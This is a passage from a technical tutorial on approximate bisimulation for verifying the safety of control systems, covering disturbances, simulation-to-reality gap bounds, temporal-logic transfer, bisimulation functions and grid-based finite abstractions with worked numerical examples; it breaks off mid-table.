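The matching clause must hold for every transition of the concrete system, including those caused by a disturbance. Suppose wind adds a number between −0.05 and 0.05 to the next state of the four-neuron closed loop, and the linear abstraction ignores it. Both systems start in [1, 2]. From the state 2, a wind of 0.03 takes the closed loop to 0.63, which is inside the unsafe set [0.62, 0.64]. A check using the old precision of 0.2 would wrongly rule this out, because the abstraction is at 0.4 or below after one step, which would put the closed loop at 0.6 or below.

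The engineer can account for the wind in the precision ε. The gap is then at most 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 after the first step. Each later step shrinks the gap to a fifth and adds at most 0.05, so the gap never exceeds 0.25, and ε = 0.25 is valid. Alternatively, the abstraction can include the wind, as z(k+1) = 0.2z(k) + w(k). It can then match each transition by using the same w, which cancels in the difference, so ε returns to 0.2. However, the reachable set is larger, with outputs up to 0.45 after one step instead of 0.4. Both approaches bound the closed-loop output after that step by 0.65.

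*Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis* (2018) makes the second option part of the definition. It adds an explicit model of the uncertainty to the concrete system's transitions and requires the abstraction to cover the enlarged system.

### From the concrete model to the real plant

The theorem relates a simpler model to the "concrete system", which is itself a mathematical model of the real plant. Even if the proof is correct, the safety guarantee can fail on hardware because of friction or delays that the model omits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, argues that the gap between simulation and reality should be part of the safety argument.

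One way to include this gap is to measure it and treat it as a disturbance. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) introduced simulation-gap functions for this purpose. For each state x and input u, such a function γ(x, u) bounds the difference between the next state of a detailed simulator and that of the mathematical model f. The simulator's next state therefore always lies in f(x, u) ± γ(x, u), so an abstraction that covers this enlarged model also covers the simulator.

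Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network for γ, so they don't have to guess its form in advance. They run the model and the simulator from a grid of states and inputs, and train the network's output to stay above the observed difference at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they add a margin based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function can change. In one experiment, a controller designed for the model alone drove a simulated wheeled robot into an obstacle, while one designed with γ included reached the target safely.

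The allowance can be the larger part of the bound. For the robot's first coordinate, the trained network stayed below 0.11 at the grid points, while the paper's constants give an allowance of about 0.2. The total, about 0.3, is as far as the robot can drive in one step at full speed. Sangeerth and Jagtap present the result as a formal guarantee for the whole state space. But they estimate some of the Lipschitz constants from data because the simulator's equations are unknown, and the guarantee fails if an estimate is too low. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half for a model with only two state variables.

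Noise is a further difficulty. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller that they had designed with the original, noise-free gap function. They ran it 1,000 times from the same initial state in a noisy simulator, and it collided in 44 runs. A controller designed with a new gap function that accounts for noise had no collisions in 1,000 runs. However, its stated guarantee of 95.95 per cent applies to the expected trajectory, the average over all runs. This is much weaker than a guarantee for each run, because the average trajectory can pass safely between two walls even if half the runs hit one wall and half hit the other.

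All three papers compare a model with a simulator, and the two later ones leave measurements on real systems to future work. Research on conformance uses real measurements. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if, at every time step and for every test case, its reachable set contains all outputs of the target system. Their method adjusts the uncertainty in a model so that its reachable sets contain all the measurements but are as small as possible. They applied it to data from a real vehicle, among other systems.

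Transferring a safety proof requires reachset conformance, but on a real plant this can be checked only for recorded runs. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) adds bounds on the probability that a model also covers new runs. These bounds assume that the recorded and new runs come from the same distribution, but not that it has a particular form. The amount of data also matters. Even if 300 new, independent runs all fit a finished model, a true failure rate of one per cent remains plausible, since the chance of seeing no failures at that rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

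With feedback, testing the plant alone can also mislead. Suppose the first output y(1) is either −1 or 1. The real plant then follows y(2) = −y(1) + u, while the model has y(2) = y(1) + u. For any fixed input u, both can produce exactly the outputs u − 1 and u + 1, so the model is reachset-conformant. If a controller then applies u = −y(1), the model always moves to 0, but the plant moves to −2 or 2. An engineer can avoid this problem by testing the closed loop as a whole or by requiring trace conformance, which means that the model can reproduce each complete output sequence of the plant under the same inputs. According to *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024), trace conformance is harder to achieve for robots with disturbances and sensor noise.

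If the concrete model contains all behaviour of the real plant in closed loop, the required margin stays at ε. If it only approximates that behaviour to within ε′, the required margin is ε + ε′ because the two errors add.

### Requirements in temporal logic

So far, safety has meant that the output is never in the unsafe set. Many other requirements concern the order of events. For example, a robot must reach a charging station and avoid a staircase until then. Linear temporal logic expresses such requirements by combining statements about the current output with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In 2007, Girard and Pappas left this topic to future research, but the basic transfer result follows from the matching of runs.

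The engineer first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to single statements about the output. Each statement, including any "not", is then equivalent to the output being in some set A. The tightened formula replaces A with the set of outputs whose whole ε-neighbourhood is in A. With ε = 0.1, "y < 1.6" becomes "y < 1.5", and "y ≥ 1.6" becomes "y ≥ 1.7". Whenever a tightened statement holds in a run of the abstraction, the original statement holds at the same step of the matching concrete run. "And", "or" and the temporal operators preserve this implication. Therefore, if every run of the abstraction satisfies the tightened formula, every run of the concrete system satisfies the original one.

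One example is the requirement that whenever y exceeds 1.2, it must later fall below 0.5. Equivalently, at every step either y ≤ 1.2 or y eventually falls below 0.5. The tightened version replaces these numbers with 1.1 and 0.4, so whenever the abstraction's output exceeds 1.1, it must later fall below 0.4.

Tightening can also make a requirement impossible to satisfy. A target interval [0.9, 1.1] shrinks to the single point 1 at ε = 0.1 and is empty at any larger ε. For the same reason, an abstraction with positive ε cannot be used in this way to show that the system's output eventually equals exactly 1.

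To show that the concrete system violates a requirement, the engineer loosens the formula instead. *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (2012) defines such a loosened formula to relate sampled control systems to their finite abstractions. If the concrete system can match every move of the abstraction, a run of the abstraction that violates the loosened formula proves that some concrete run violates the original.

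Several kinds of property do not transfer in this way:

- **Convergence.** If the abstraction's output converges to 0, the concrete output eventually stays close to the interval [−ε, ε], but it may oscillate there forever.
- **Rates of change.** The difference between two consecutive outputs can be wrong by 2ε. With ε = 0.1 and a sampling period of 0.1, a speed computed from them can be wrong by 2, which is useless for checking a speed limit of 1.
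- **Deadlines, if the relation tolerates timing errors.** The abstraction may meet a deadline that the concrete system misses, so the deadline needs its own margin.
- **Properties that link several steps, if only the reachable sets are known to be close.** Suppose a model's output is −1 or 1 and never changes, while the real output may switch sign at each step. The reachable sets are the same, but "the sign never changes" holds only for the model. Lützow and colleagues give trace conformance as the condition under which linear temporal logic transfers.

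Some requirements concern the choices still open to a system and cannot be checked on a single run. The "late" and "early" systems from the comparison of distances differ only in these choices, so no formula of linear temporal logic distinguishes them. To transfer such a requirement, the relation must hold in both directions, and the sets must again be tightened. For random systems, the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) similarly reports that an approximate probabilistic bisimulation preserves robust versions of formulas about probabilities.

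## Bounding the error with a bisimulation function

Transferring a safety proof from an abstraction to the concrete system requires a valid precision ε. In the small examples so far, one could find ε by following the gap between the outputs from step to step. For larger systems, one can use a bisimulation function, which assigns to each pair of states a number that bounds the distance between their outputs now and at all later times.

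### The definition and the game over initial states

Let V be a function that assigns a number V(q₁, q₂) ≥ 0 to each pair of states of T₁ and T₂. V is a bisimulation function if every pair satisfies three conditions:

1. V(q₁, q₂) is at least the distance between the outputs of q₁ and q₂.
2. For every transition q₁ —σ→ q₁′ there is a transition q₂ —σ→ q₂′ with V(q₁′, q₂′) ≤ V(q₁, q₂).
3. The same holds with the roles of the two systems swapped.

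A simulation function only has to satisfy conditions 1 and 2. Girard and Pappas also require the level sets of V to be closed, which helps ensure that a best answer to each move exists. They prove that the branching distance b is the smallest simulation function. Computing b requires solving an equation over all pairs of states, but a proposed V only has to satisfy inequalities. Any V that satisfies them gives a valid bound, although it may be much larger than b.

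The level set of V at ε, which contains all pairs with V(q₁, q₂) ≤ ε, is an ε-approximate bisimulation relation. Condition 1 ensures that the outputs of every pair in the set are at most ε apart. Conditions 2 and 3 ensure that each system can match any move of the other without increasing V, so the new pair is also in the set.

One function therefore gives a relation for every ε, and the remaining task is to find the smallest ε whose level set covers the initial states. This is a game in which an opponent picks an initial state of T₁ to maximize V, and the engineer then picks an initial state of T₂ to minimize it. They play again with the systems swapped, and ε is the larger of the two results. A safety proof needs only the first round, because only the initial states of T₁, the concrete system, must have partners.

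### A worked example

Take a concrete system with two state variables and output x₁:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −10x₂.

The variable x₂ dies out ten times as fast as x₁ would on its own, so an engineer might drop it and use the abstraction dz/dt = −z with output z. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and z can each start anywhere in [−1, 1]. A bisimulation function for this pair is

V = |x₁ − z| + 0.1·|x₂|.

V is at least |x₁ − z|, the distance between the outputs. The gap g = x₁ − z satisfies dg/dt = −g + x₂, so |g| changes at a rate of at most −|g| + |x₂|. Since 0.1·|x₂| falls at the rate |x₂|, the sum V changes at a rate of at most −|g| and so never increases. Each system has only one possible trajectory from a given state, so this proves conditions 2 and 3 together.

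The term 0.1·|x₂| accounts for error that has not appeared yet. If x₂ starts at 1, it decays as e^(−10t) and can add at most 0.1 to the gap, because that is the total area under this curve.

In the game, if the opponent picks (x₁, x₂), the engineer's best answer is z = x₁, which gives V = 0.1·|x₂|, at most 0.1. If the opponent picks z, the engineer can make V zero by answering x₁ = z and x₂ = 0. So ε = 0.1.

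This system is simple enough to solve exactly. If z starts at x₁(0), the gap is

g(t) = x₂(0)·(e^(−t) − e^(−10t))/9,

which peaks at about 0.077 when x₂(0) = 1 and t ≈ 0.26. The bound of 0.1 is about 30 per cent too high, because it ignores the term −|g|, the gap's own tendency to shrink.

The bound is even more conservative for safety verification. The output x₁ cannot rise above 1, because its rate of change at x₁ = 1 is −1 + x₂, which is zero or negative. Similarly, x₁ cannot fall below −1, so both systems have the reachable set [−1, 1]. Yet if the unsafe set is y ≥ 1.05, the gap of 0.05 between the two sets is less than ε, so the verdict is "undecided".

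The same kind of function works for the closed loop with the four-neuron controller and its linear abstraction z(k+1) = 0.2z(k). Here we can use

V(x, z) = |x − z| + 0.2·max(|x| − 1, 0).

The last term is the error the abstraction will make at the next step when x lies outside [−1, 1]. After that step, the new x is between −0.6 and 0.6, so the term is zero. The new gap is at most 0.2·|x − z| + 0.2·max(|x| − 1, 0), which is no more than the old V. With z = x at the start, V is at most 0.2, the precision found earlier. This function was easy to find from the table of the closed loop's three linear pieces, but a network with hundreds of units has far too many pieces to list in a table.

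### Quadratic functions for linear systems

Condition 2 resembles the requirement on a Lyapunov function, a non-negative function of a system's state that never increases along a trajectory. Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove stability. A bisimulation function is similar but bounds the gap between the outputs of two systems, so many methods for finding Lyapunov functions also work for bisimulation functions.

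Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, work this out for linear systems. Let s be the vector that lists the states of both systems, let ds/dt = As describe their joint motion without disturbances, and let Cs be the difference between their outputs. They look for a function of the form V = √(sᵀMs), where M is a symmetric matrix. Such a V is a bisimulation function if

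M ≥ CᵀC and AᵀM + MA ≤ 0.

An inequality P ≥ Q between symmetric matrices means that sᵀPs ≥ sᵀQs for every vector s. The condition on the left makes V at least as large as the output gap, and the one on the right prevents V from increasing. Both are linear in the entries of M, so semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, can search for a suitable M.

It takes less computation to write M = CᵀC + N and solve for N. The engineer chooses a matrix Q such that Q and Q − (AᵀCᵀC + CᵀCA) are both positive semidefinite, then solves the Lyapunov equation AᵀN + NA = −Q. This equation is linear in the entries of N and has exactly one solution if both systems are stable.

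For the worked example, we can describe the pair by the gap g and the variable x₂. One choice of Q in this method gives

V = √(g² + 0.025·x₂²).

One can check this by hand, because V² changes at the rate −2g² + 2g·x₂ − 0.5·x₂² = −2(g − x₂/2)², which is never positive. With g = 0 and |x₂| ≤ 1 at the start, ε = √0.025 ≈ 0.158. A function with a cross term, √(1.27g² + 0.12g·x₂ + 0.0134x₂²), also satisfies both matrix inequalities and lowers ε to 0.116, close to the 0.1 from the hand-made function. A computer can find this function without anyone needing insight into the system.

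Girard and Pappas prove that a quadratic bisimulation function exists for any two stable linear systems without disturbances. If their initial sets are bounded, the two systems are therefore approximately bisimilar with some finite precision ε. This guarantee is weak, because the outputs of two stable systems are bounded anyway and ε may be as large as the outputs.

### Disturbances and unstable parts

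A quadratic bisimulation function is zero when both states are zero, so it can exist only if two systems that start at zero always have identical outputs. This is usually false if a disturbance acts on only one of them. Girard and Pappas therefore use V = max(α, √(sᵀMs)), where the constant α accounts for the error that disturbances can sustain. The term √(sᵀMs) must now shrink at some positive rate λ, which changes the second inequality to AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0. The constant α must be at least the greatest rate at which disturbances can increase √(sᵀMs), divided by λ. This rate allows for the disturbance in one system being chosen to counteract the disturbance in the other.

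In their example, the concrete system is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁, with a disturbance u₁ between 0 and 1, and the abstraction is dx₂/dt = −x₂. This gives the bisimulation function V = max(|x₁ − x₂|, 1), so ε is 1 if the initial states match. No smaller bound is possible for this abstraction, since a constant disturbance of 1 drives x₁ towards 1 while x₂ goes to 0. But a better abstraction is easy to find. If dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 0.5, the unmatched part of the disturbance is between −0.5 and 0.5, and ε falls to 0.5. If the abstraction keeps the full disturbance, its disturbance can equal u₁ and ε is zero.

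The matching system may choose its disturbance after seeing the other system's choice. Girard and Pappas point out that this makes a bisimulation function easier to find than a robust control Lyapunov function, a related tool that requires the controller to choose its input without knowing the disturbance.

In an unstable system, a small gap between two growing states usually grows without limit, and then no V can be finite everywhere. Girard and Pappas split each system into an unstable part, whose state can grow, and a stable part, whose state decays. They set V to infinity unless an exact bisimulation relates the unstable parts, and use the method for stable systems on the stable parts. In practice, the abstraction keeps the unstable part unchanged and reduces the number of variables only in the stable part.

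### Why a larger margin allows a coarser model

Each variable that an engineer drops adds to ε, and a variable that decays slowly adds more than one that decays quickly. Suppose the worked example has a third variable:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + x₃, dx₂/dt = −10x₂, dx₃/dt = −2x₃,

with x₂ and x₃ starting in [−1, 1]. By the same argument as before, dropping x₂ costs 0.1 and dropping x₃ costs 0.5. The engineer can choose among these abstractions:

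| Variables kept | Precision ε | Gap to the unsafe set must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A more robustly safe system is easier to verify because it can be proved safe with fewer variables. One variable is enough for a proof if the abstraction's reachable set stays 0.7 away from the unsafe set, but at a distance of 0.3 the engineer has to keep x₃ as well.

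The 100-variable system, which has no disturbances, follows this pattern. The result was inconclusive with a six-variable abstraction, but a ten-variable abstraction proved safety. The four extra variables cover the stable directions in which the state decays most slowly. For each abstraction, Girard and Pappas solved a Lyapunov equation to find a quadratic bisimulation function, then solved the game over initial states to get ε. This is only one system, and they chose the dynamics of its 94 stable dimensions at random. They report the same pattern for a smaller system with disturbances, which has ten variables, ten inputs and two outputs. The result was inconclusive with an abstraction containing its four unstable variables, but adding two more variables was enough to prove safety.

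Safety depends on the largest error at any moment, from any allowed initial state. Methods for shrinking linear models existed long before approximate bisimulation, but most do not bound this error. They usually assume that the system starts at rest, so they ignore the effect of the initial state. Many also bound the total squared error over time, which can be small even if the error briefly spikes.

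### How tight the computed bounds are

*Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) adapts one of these older methods, balanced truncation, to safety verification. Balanced truncation ranks the directions of the state space by how strongly inputs affect them and how strongly they affect the output, and drops the lowest-ranked ones. The paper bounds the resulting output error by a sum of two parts, one caused by the initial state and one by the input.

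They calculated this sum in two ways. Their "theoretical" bound uses only formulas and is very fast to compute. Their "mixed" bound uses matrix inequalities for the initial state and a simulation for the input. They compared both with MATISSE, a Matlab toolbox that implements the bisimulation functions of Girard and Pappas. In the table, a pair of numbers gives separate bounds for two outputs, while MATISSE gives one bound for all outputs together.

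| System | Variables, full → reduced | MATISSE | Mixed | Theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 8 → 5 | 2.1 | 0.0025, 0.047 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Helicopter | 28 → 20 | 0.84 | 0.0073, 0.018 | 0.28, 0.95 |
| Helicopter | 28 → 10 | 160 | 0.03, 0.053 | 1.3, 1.9 |
| Building | 48 → 25 | 0.0096 | 0.013 | 0.09 |
| Building | 48 → 6 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.28 |
| Partial differential equation | 84 → 30 | 0.75 | 0.033 | 1 |
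| Partial differential equation | 84 → 20 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 1 |
| Space station component | 270 → 10 | None in 2 hours | None in 2 hours | 1.7 for each of 3 outputs |
| Largest test model | 1,006 → 10 | None in 2 hours | None in 2 hours | 3.5 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the bisimulation bounds can be very conservative, and some are useless. The motor's unsafe region is only 0.05 wide in its first output, so a bound of 2.1 can hardly prove anything. They blame ill-conditioned matrices, which magnify small numerical errors in the optimisation. In the table, MATISSE's bound for the partial differential equation is about 20 times larger with 30 variables than with 20, which fits this explanation because a more detailed model should normally be more accurate.

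For the building with 25 variables, the MATISSE bound is smaller than the mixed bound, although they write that the mixed bound is much tighter wherever MATISSE gives a result. Neither bound is much use for this building, because its unsafe region begins at an output of 0.008. Even the smaller bound, 0.0096, could prove safety only if the abstraction's output stayed below −0.0016.

The mixed bound also depends on a simulation, and Tran and colleagues warn that numerical errors could make the simulated value too low. They suggest increasing it by a fixed percentage, which is sound only if the simulation error is below that percentage. The part of the mixed bound that covers the initial state uses essentially the same matrix inequalities as Girard and Pappas, but Tran and colleagues apply them to one output at a time, look for a small matrix, and handle the input separately. Their results therefore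 count more against one way of computing a bisimulation function than against using bisimulation functions at all. Part of the difference may also come from the reduced models, since MATISSE constructs its own.

Computing time is a more basic limit. Tran and colleagues estimate that the work for the bisimulation bound grows as the sixth power of the number of variables, so doubling that number multiplies the work by 64. On their laptop, MATISSE took between 42 and 230 seconds for the system with 84 variables. Girard and Pappas needed only about 4 seconds for the ten-variable abstraction of their 100-variable system, on a much older machine (a 700 MHz Pentium 3). Their computation was probably faster because their system had no inputs, so a Lyapunov equation was enough, whereas a system with inputs requires matrix inequalities and a further optimisation.

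A tight bound can be worth computing because analysing the full system also takes time. For the building, the reachability tool SpaceEx took 893 seconds to cover 20 seconds of motion with all 48 variables. With six variables it took about 20 seconds, and computing the mixed bound took another 24. Without an abstraction, the analysis of the three largest systems exceeded the two-hour limit. To prove the space station component safe over the same 20 seconds, Tran and colleagues combined a formula for the initial state with a simulation for the input. This lowered the bounds from 1.7 to less than 0.0005 for each output.

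### Polynomial systems

For nonlinear systems, V usually can't be found by solving a Lyapunov equation. *Approximate Bisimulations for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2005) gives similar conditions and shows how to check them by computer, using sums of squares, for systems without disturbances. As Girard and colleagues describe the method, both systems must have polynomial equations and outputs, and V is the square root of a polynomial q. The difference between q and the squared output gap and the rate at which q decreases are then also polynomials, and both must be non-negative everywhere.

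Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative is hard in general. But a sum of squares of polynomials is always non-negative, and a semidefinite program can search for such a sum. The search may miss a valid q, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares.

For example, suppose the concrete system is dx/dt = −x − x³ and the abstraction is dz/dt = −z, each with its state as its output. The polynomial

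q = (x − z)² + x⁴/8

exceeds the squared gap by x⁴/8, which is a square. It decreases at the rate 2(x − z + x³/2)² + x⁴/2, which is a sum of two squares. So V = √q is a bisimulation function. If both systems start at the same state in [−1, 1], then ε = √(1/8) ≈ 0.35.

The true largest gap is only about 0.13. Much of the excess comes from requiring the inequalities to hold for every real x, although x never leaves [−1, 1]. On that interval, x⁴/16 is enough in place of x⁴/8, and ε falls to 0.25. An engineer who knows a region that the trajectories can't leave should therefore include it in the search.

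### Systems that switch between modes

A hybrid system has a different differential equation in each mode, so Girard and colleagues use a separate simulation function V and a separate error bound β for each mode. They assume that both systems have the same modes and the same possible switches. The abstraction then approximately simulates the concrete system, with ε equal to the largest β, if four conditions hold for every pair of states within the bound for their mode:

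- If the concrete system may stay in the mode, so may the abstraction.
- If the concrete system may switch, so may the abstraction.
- If a switch resets the state, V after the reset is at most the β of the new mode.
- Every concrete initial state has an abstract partner with V at most β.

Since the two systems must switch together from slightly different states, the abstraction needs wider switching conditions, which may cause false alarms.

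The condition on resets is the hardest to satisfy because it links the bounds of different modes. If the system can cycle between two modes and each reset doubles V, each β must be at least twice the other, which no positive numbers can satisfy. Girard and colleagues give three cases in which suitable bounds can be computed. In a system without cycles, one can compute the bounds mode by mode, in order. If the state after a reset does not depend on the state before it, each mode's bound is independent of the others. If resets never increase V, all modes can share one bound.

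One application is a robot that moves in a plane and switches between six directions of travel. In each mode, the full model has six continuous variables: two each for position, velocity and the controller's internal state. The abstraction keeps only the position, which changes at exactly the commanded velocity. The same bisimulation function works for all six modes and gives an error bound of ε = 0.4. The reachability algorithm did not terminate on the full model, but the abstraction's reachable set could be computed exactly. This set shows that the robot stays in a ring around the origin forever.

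### Adding the abstract input to the function

When an engineer designs a controller on the abstraction, the choice of V also determines which commands the concrete system can follow. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a vehicle whose state is its position p and speed v, and whose input is its acceleration. The abstraction has only a position p̂, and its input û is the speed. An abstract controller can therefore command instant changes in speed that the vehicle can't follow.

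In an earlier method of Girard and Pappas, V compares the concrete state only with the abstract state. For this vehicle, V is a quadratic function of p − p̂ and v, so a high speed counts as an error even when it equals the commanded speed. Huang and colleagues instead relate triples of a concrete state, an abstract state and an abstract input. Their V depends on p − p̂ and v − û, so steady travel at the commanded speed adds no error. With the matrix from their case study, the older form of V is at least 1.97 whenever the vehicle moves at speed 1, above the target precision of 0.5.

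The vehicle's acceleration comes from a fixed formula, called an interface:

u = −1.33·(p − p̂) − 1.41·(v − û).

Under this interface, V shrinks unless û is changing. If û changes at a rate of at most r, V settles at or below about 8.2·r. Huang and colleagues use r = 0.0486, which gives a bound of about 0.4 and leaves 0.1 for sudden jumps in the command. In one test, the commanded speed rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 50 seconds and then stayed there. The output error remained below 0.5 with the new method but exceeded 0.5 with the older one.

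The new relation achieves this by requiring only that the concrete system can follow some abstract input from each related triple, whereas an ordinary alternating relation requires it to follow every abstract input. The abstract controller must therefore respect the limits on how fast û changes and how far it jumps. The published limit on jumps applies to each jump separately and doesn't account for error left over from earlier ones. Two jumps in quick succession could each satisfy it and still push V above 0.5, so the jumps also need enough time between them. In the case study they are far apart. The method for constructing V and the interface applies only to linear systems, and Huang and colleagues leave nonlinear ones to future work.

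## Building a finite abstraction on a grid

The abstractions so far mostly kept a continuous state and had fewer variables or simpler equations than the concrete system. An engineer can also make the number of states finite by covering the state space with a grid and rounding every state to a grid point. A computer can then find every state the abstraction can reach by following the transitions between grid points. But every step adds a rounding error, so the precision ε depends on whether these errors shrink or accumulate over time.

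### The procedure and its error

1. If the concrete system runs in continuous time, choose a sampling time τ and look at the state only at multiples of τ. A discrete-time system doesn't need this step.
2. Choose a bounded domain that trajectories can't leave, and cut it into cells of equal size. The centres of the cells are the grid points, and these are the abstraction's states. The cell half-width η is the largest distance from a state to the grid point of its cell.
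3. For each grid point q, compute its successor f(q), find the cell that contains f(q), and draw an arrow from q to the grid point of that cell.
4. Make a grid point initial if its cell contains an initial state of the concrete system.

The natural relation pairs a state x with every grid point q at most ε away. For this to be an approximate bisimulation, the two next states must also be at most ε apart. Let L be the contraction factor, a bound on how much one step multiplies the distance between two states. Then f(x) and f(q) are at most Lε apart, and rounding f(q) to a grid point moves it by at most η. The new distance is therefore at most Lε + η, and the relation is valid if

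Lε + η ≤ ε.

For L below 1, this means ε ≥ η/(1 − L). The condition covers both directions of the bisimulation because each system has only one possible move from each state.

The factor 1/(1 − L) is the sum 1 + L + L² + …, where each term is an older rounding error, shrunk by another factor of L. The total is 1.67 times the half-width when L = 0.4, 10 times when L = 0.9, and 100 times when L = 0.99. If L is 1 or more, no ε satisfies the condition.

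When L = 1, the gap between the abstraction and the concrete system can grow without limit. An example is x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.03, with cells 0.1 wide and grid points at 0.05, 0.15 and so on. The successor of 0.05 is 0.08, which is in the same cell and rounds back to 0.05. The abstraction therefore stays at 0.05 forever, while the concrete state grows by 0.03 at each step.

### The example loop with 40 and 80 cells

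For the closed loop with the four-neuron controller, L, the steepest slope of f on [−2, 2], is 0.4. Dividing this domain into 40 cells gives a cell width of 0.1 and η = 0.05, so ε = 0.05/0.6 ≈ 0.083.

Suppose the loop starts in [1.5, 2]. The initial grid points are 1.55, 1.65, 1.75, 1.85 and 1.95, and the abstraction moves as follows.

| Grid point | Successor under f | Next grid point |
|---|---|---|
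| 1.55, 1.65 | 0.42, 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1.75 | 0.50, on a cell boundary | 0.45 or 0.55 |
| 1.85, 1.95 | 0.54, 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Every path reaches 0.05 and stays there, so the table covers unlimited time. The lowest abstract state is 0.05, so the concrete state never falls below 0.05 − 0.083 = −0.033. If the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.1, the gap is 0.15, which is greater than ε, and the loop is safe. If the unsafe set is x ≤ −0.02, the gap is 0.07, which is less than ε, and the verdict is "undecided".

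With 80 cells, η is 0.025, ε is 0.042, and the lowest abstract state is 0.025. The gap between that state and the region x ≤ −0.02 is now 0.045, which is just larger than ε and therefore enough to prove safety.

A finer grid doesn't always help. With 81 cells, one grid point is exactly at 0, and the abstraction reaches it. The precision improves slightly to 0.041, but the gap to x ≤ −0.02 falls to 0.02, so the verdict is "undecided" again. With an odd number of cells, it takes 167 to settle the question.

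The actual state stays positive forever because f(x) is positive whenever x is. No grid of this kind can prove this, because ε is always larger than the distance from the lowest grid point to 0.

### Incremental stability

The condition Lε + η ≤ ε requires distances to shrink at every step. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, proved a more general version for systems that are incrementally globally asymptotically stable, or δ-GAS. In such a system, any two trajectories under the same input satisfy

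‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t).

The function β increases from zero as the initial distance grows and falls to zero as time passes. For a system with contraction factor L, a valid choice is β(r, k) = Lᵏ·r, where r is the initial distance and k is the number of steps. In general, β can exceed the initial distance for a while, so two trajectories may move apart before they converge.

Their theorem states that the sampled system and its grid abstraction are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if

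β(ε, τ) + μ + η ≤ ε.

(They write η/2 instead of η because their η is the spacing between grid points.) The number μ bounds the error from keeping only some of the inputs. From each grid point, every state the system can reach in time τ must be within μ of a state it can reach with one of the inputs kept. A closed loop with a fixed controller has no free input, so μ is zero.

For a δ-GAS system, suitable parameters always exist. A long enough τ makes β(ε, τ) smaller than ε, and the engineer can then choose μ and η small enough that the errors they add total at most ε − β(ε, τ). The proof compares only states at most ε apart, so the bound β needs to hold only for those pairs.

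The theorem assumes that successors are computed exactly. If a numerical solver can be off by up to ν, Pola and colleagues suggest drawing an arrow only to grid points within η − ν of the computed successor. But a successor near the edge of a cell may then have no grid point in range. It is safer to round as before and add ν to the left side of the condition.

Some kind of stability is necessary. Pola and colleagues show that dx/dt = x on the whole real line has no approximately bisimilar abstraction with countably many states, for any fixed ε. There are more real numbers than abstract states, so two different real states must be related to the same abstract state. The distance between their trajectories grows exponentially until it exceeds 2ε, at which point no abstract output can be within ε of both.

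#### Choosing the sampling time

A longer sampling time lets the distances shrink more between samples, so the grid can be coarser. For dx/dt = −x on [−1, 1], L is e^(−τ), and reaching ε = 0.1 takes 106 cells with τ = 0.1 but only 16 with τ = 1. However, the motion between samples requires an extra margin of τ/2 at a speed of at most 1. This margin grows from 0.05 to 0.5, which raises the total from 0.15 to 0.6.

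Pola and colleagues' example, a pendulum with friction, has the same problem. They derive β(r, t) = 6.17·e^(−2.08t)·r, so the condition can't hold for any τ below about 0.87 seconds. With τ = 2 and η = 0.2, they reach ε = 0.25 with only 25 grid points, for angles and angular speeds between −1 and 1. But the midpoint between two samples is 1 second from either one, and at a speed of 1 the angle can change by 1 in that time. A proof that also covers the time between samples would need a margin of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 in angle, and the domain extends only 1 from its centre.

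Most of the computation for this abstraction comes from the large number of inputs. The torque ranges from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.00015, so each of the 25 states has 20,001 possible inputs.

#### When a single step stretches distances

For a linear system, the factor multiplying ε is a matrix norm. Pola and Tabuada use the condition ‖e^(Aτ)‖ε + μ + η < ε in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems affected by disturbances*, again with η as the half-width. They also allow disturbances, which they handle with an alternating form of approximate bisimulation.

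The matrix of a stable system can have a norm above 1. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (Long, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-variable discrete-time example whose matrix has norm 1.52, although its largest eigenvalue has magnitude 0.60. All trajectories converge, but a single step can increase a distance by up to 52%, so the simple grid condition fails.

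One remedy is to treat several steps as one. For this matrix, three steps together multiply any distance by at most about 0.82, so the condition has a solution if the abstraction records every third state. The other remedy requires finding a function V that measures distance and shrinks at every step, like the bisimulation functions above. Girard uses this for systems that switch between modes. The relation contains all pairs with V(x, q) ≤ c. One step multiplies V by at most e^(−κτ), and rounding increases it by at most some γ(η), so the condition becomes e^(−κτ)·c + γ(η) ≤ c, which has the same form as before.

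### How the number of cells grows

A grid with 40 cells along each axis has 40ⁿ cells in n dimensions. The table assumes that each variable ranges over [−2, 2], that the error in each variable may be at most ε, and that L stays the same as the dimension grows.

| Variables | L = 0.4, ε = 0.083 | L = 0.4, ε = 0.042 | L = 0.9, ε = 0.083 |
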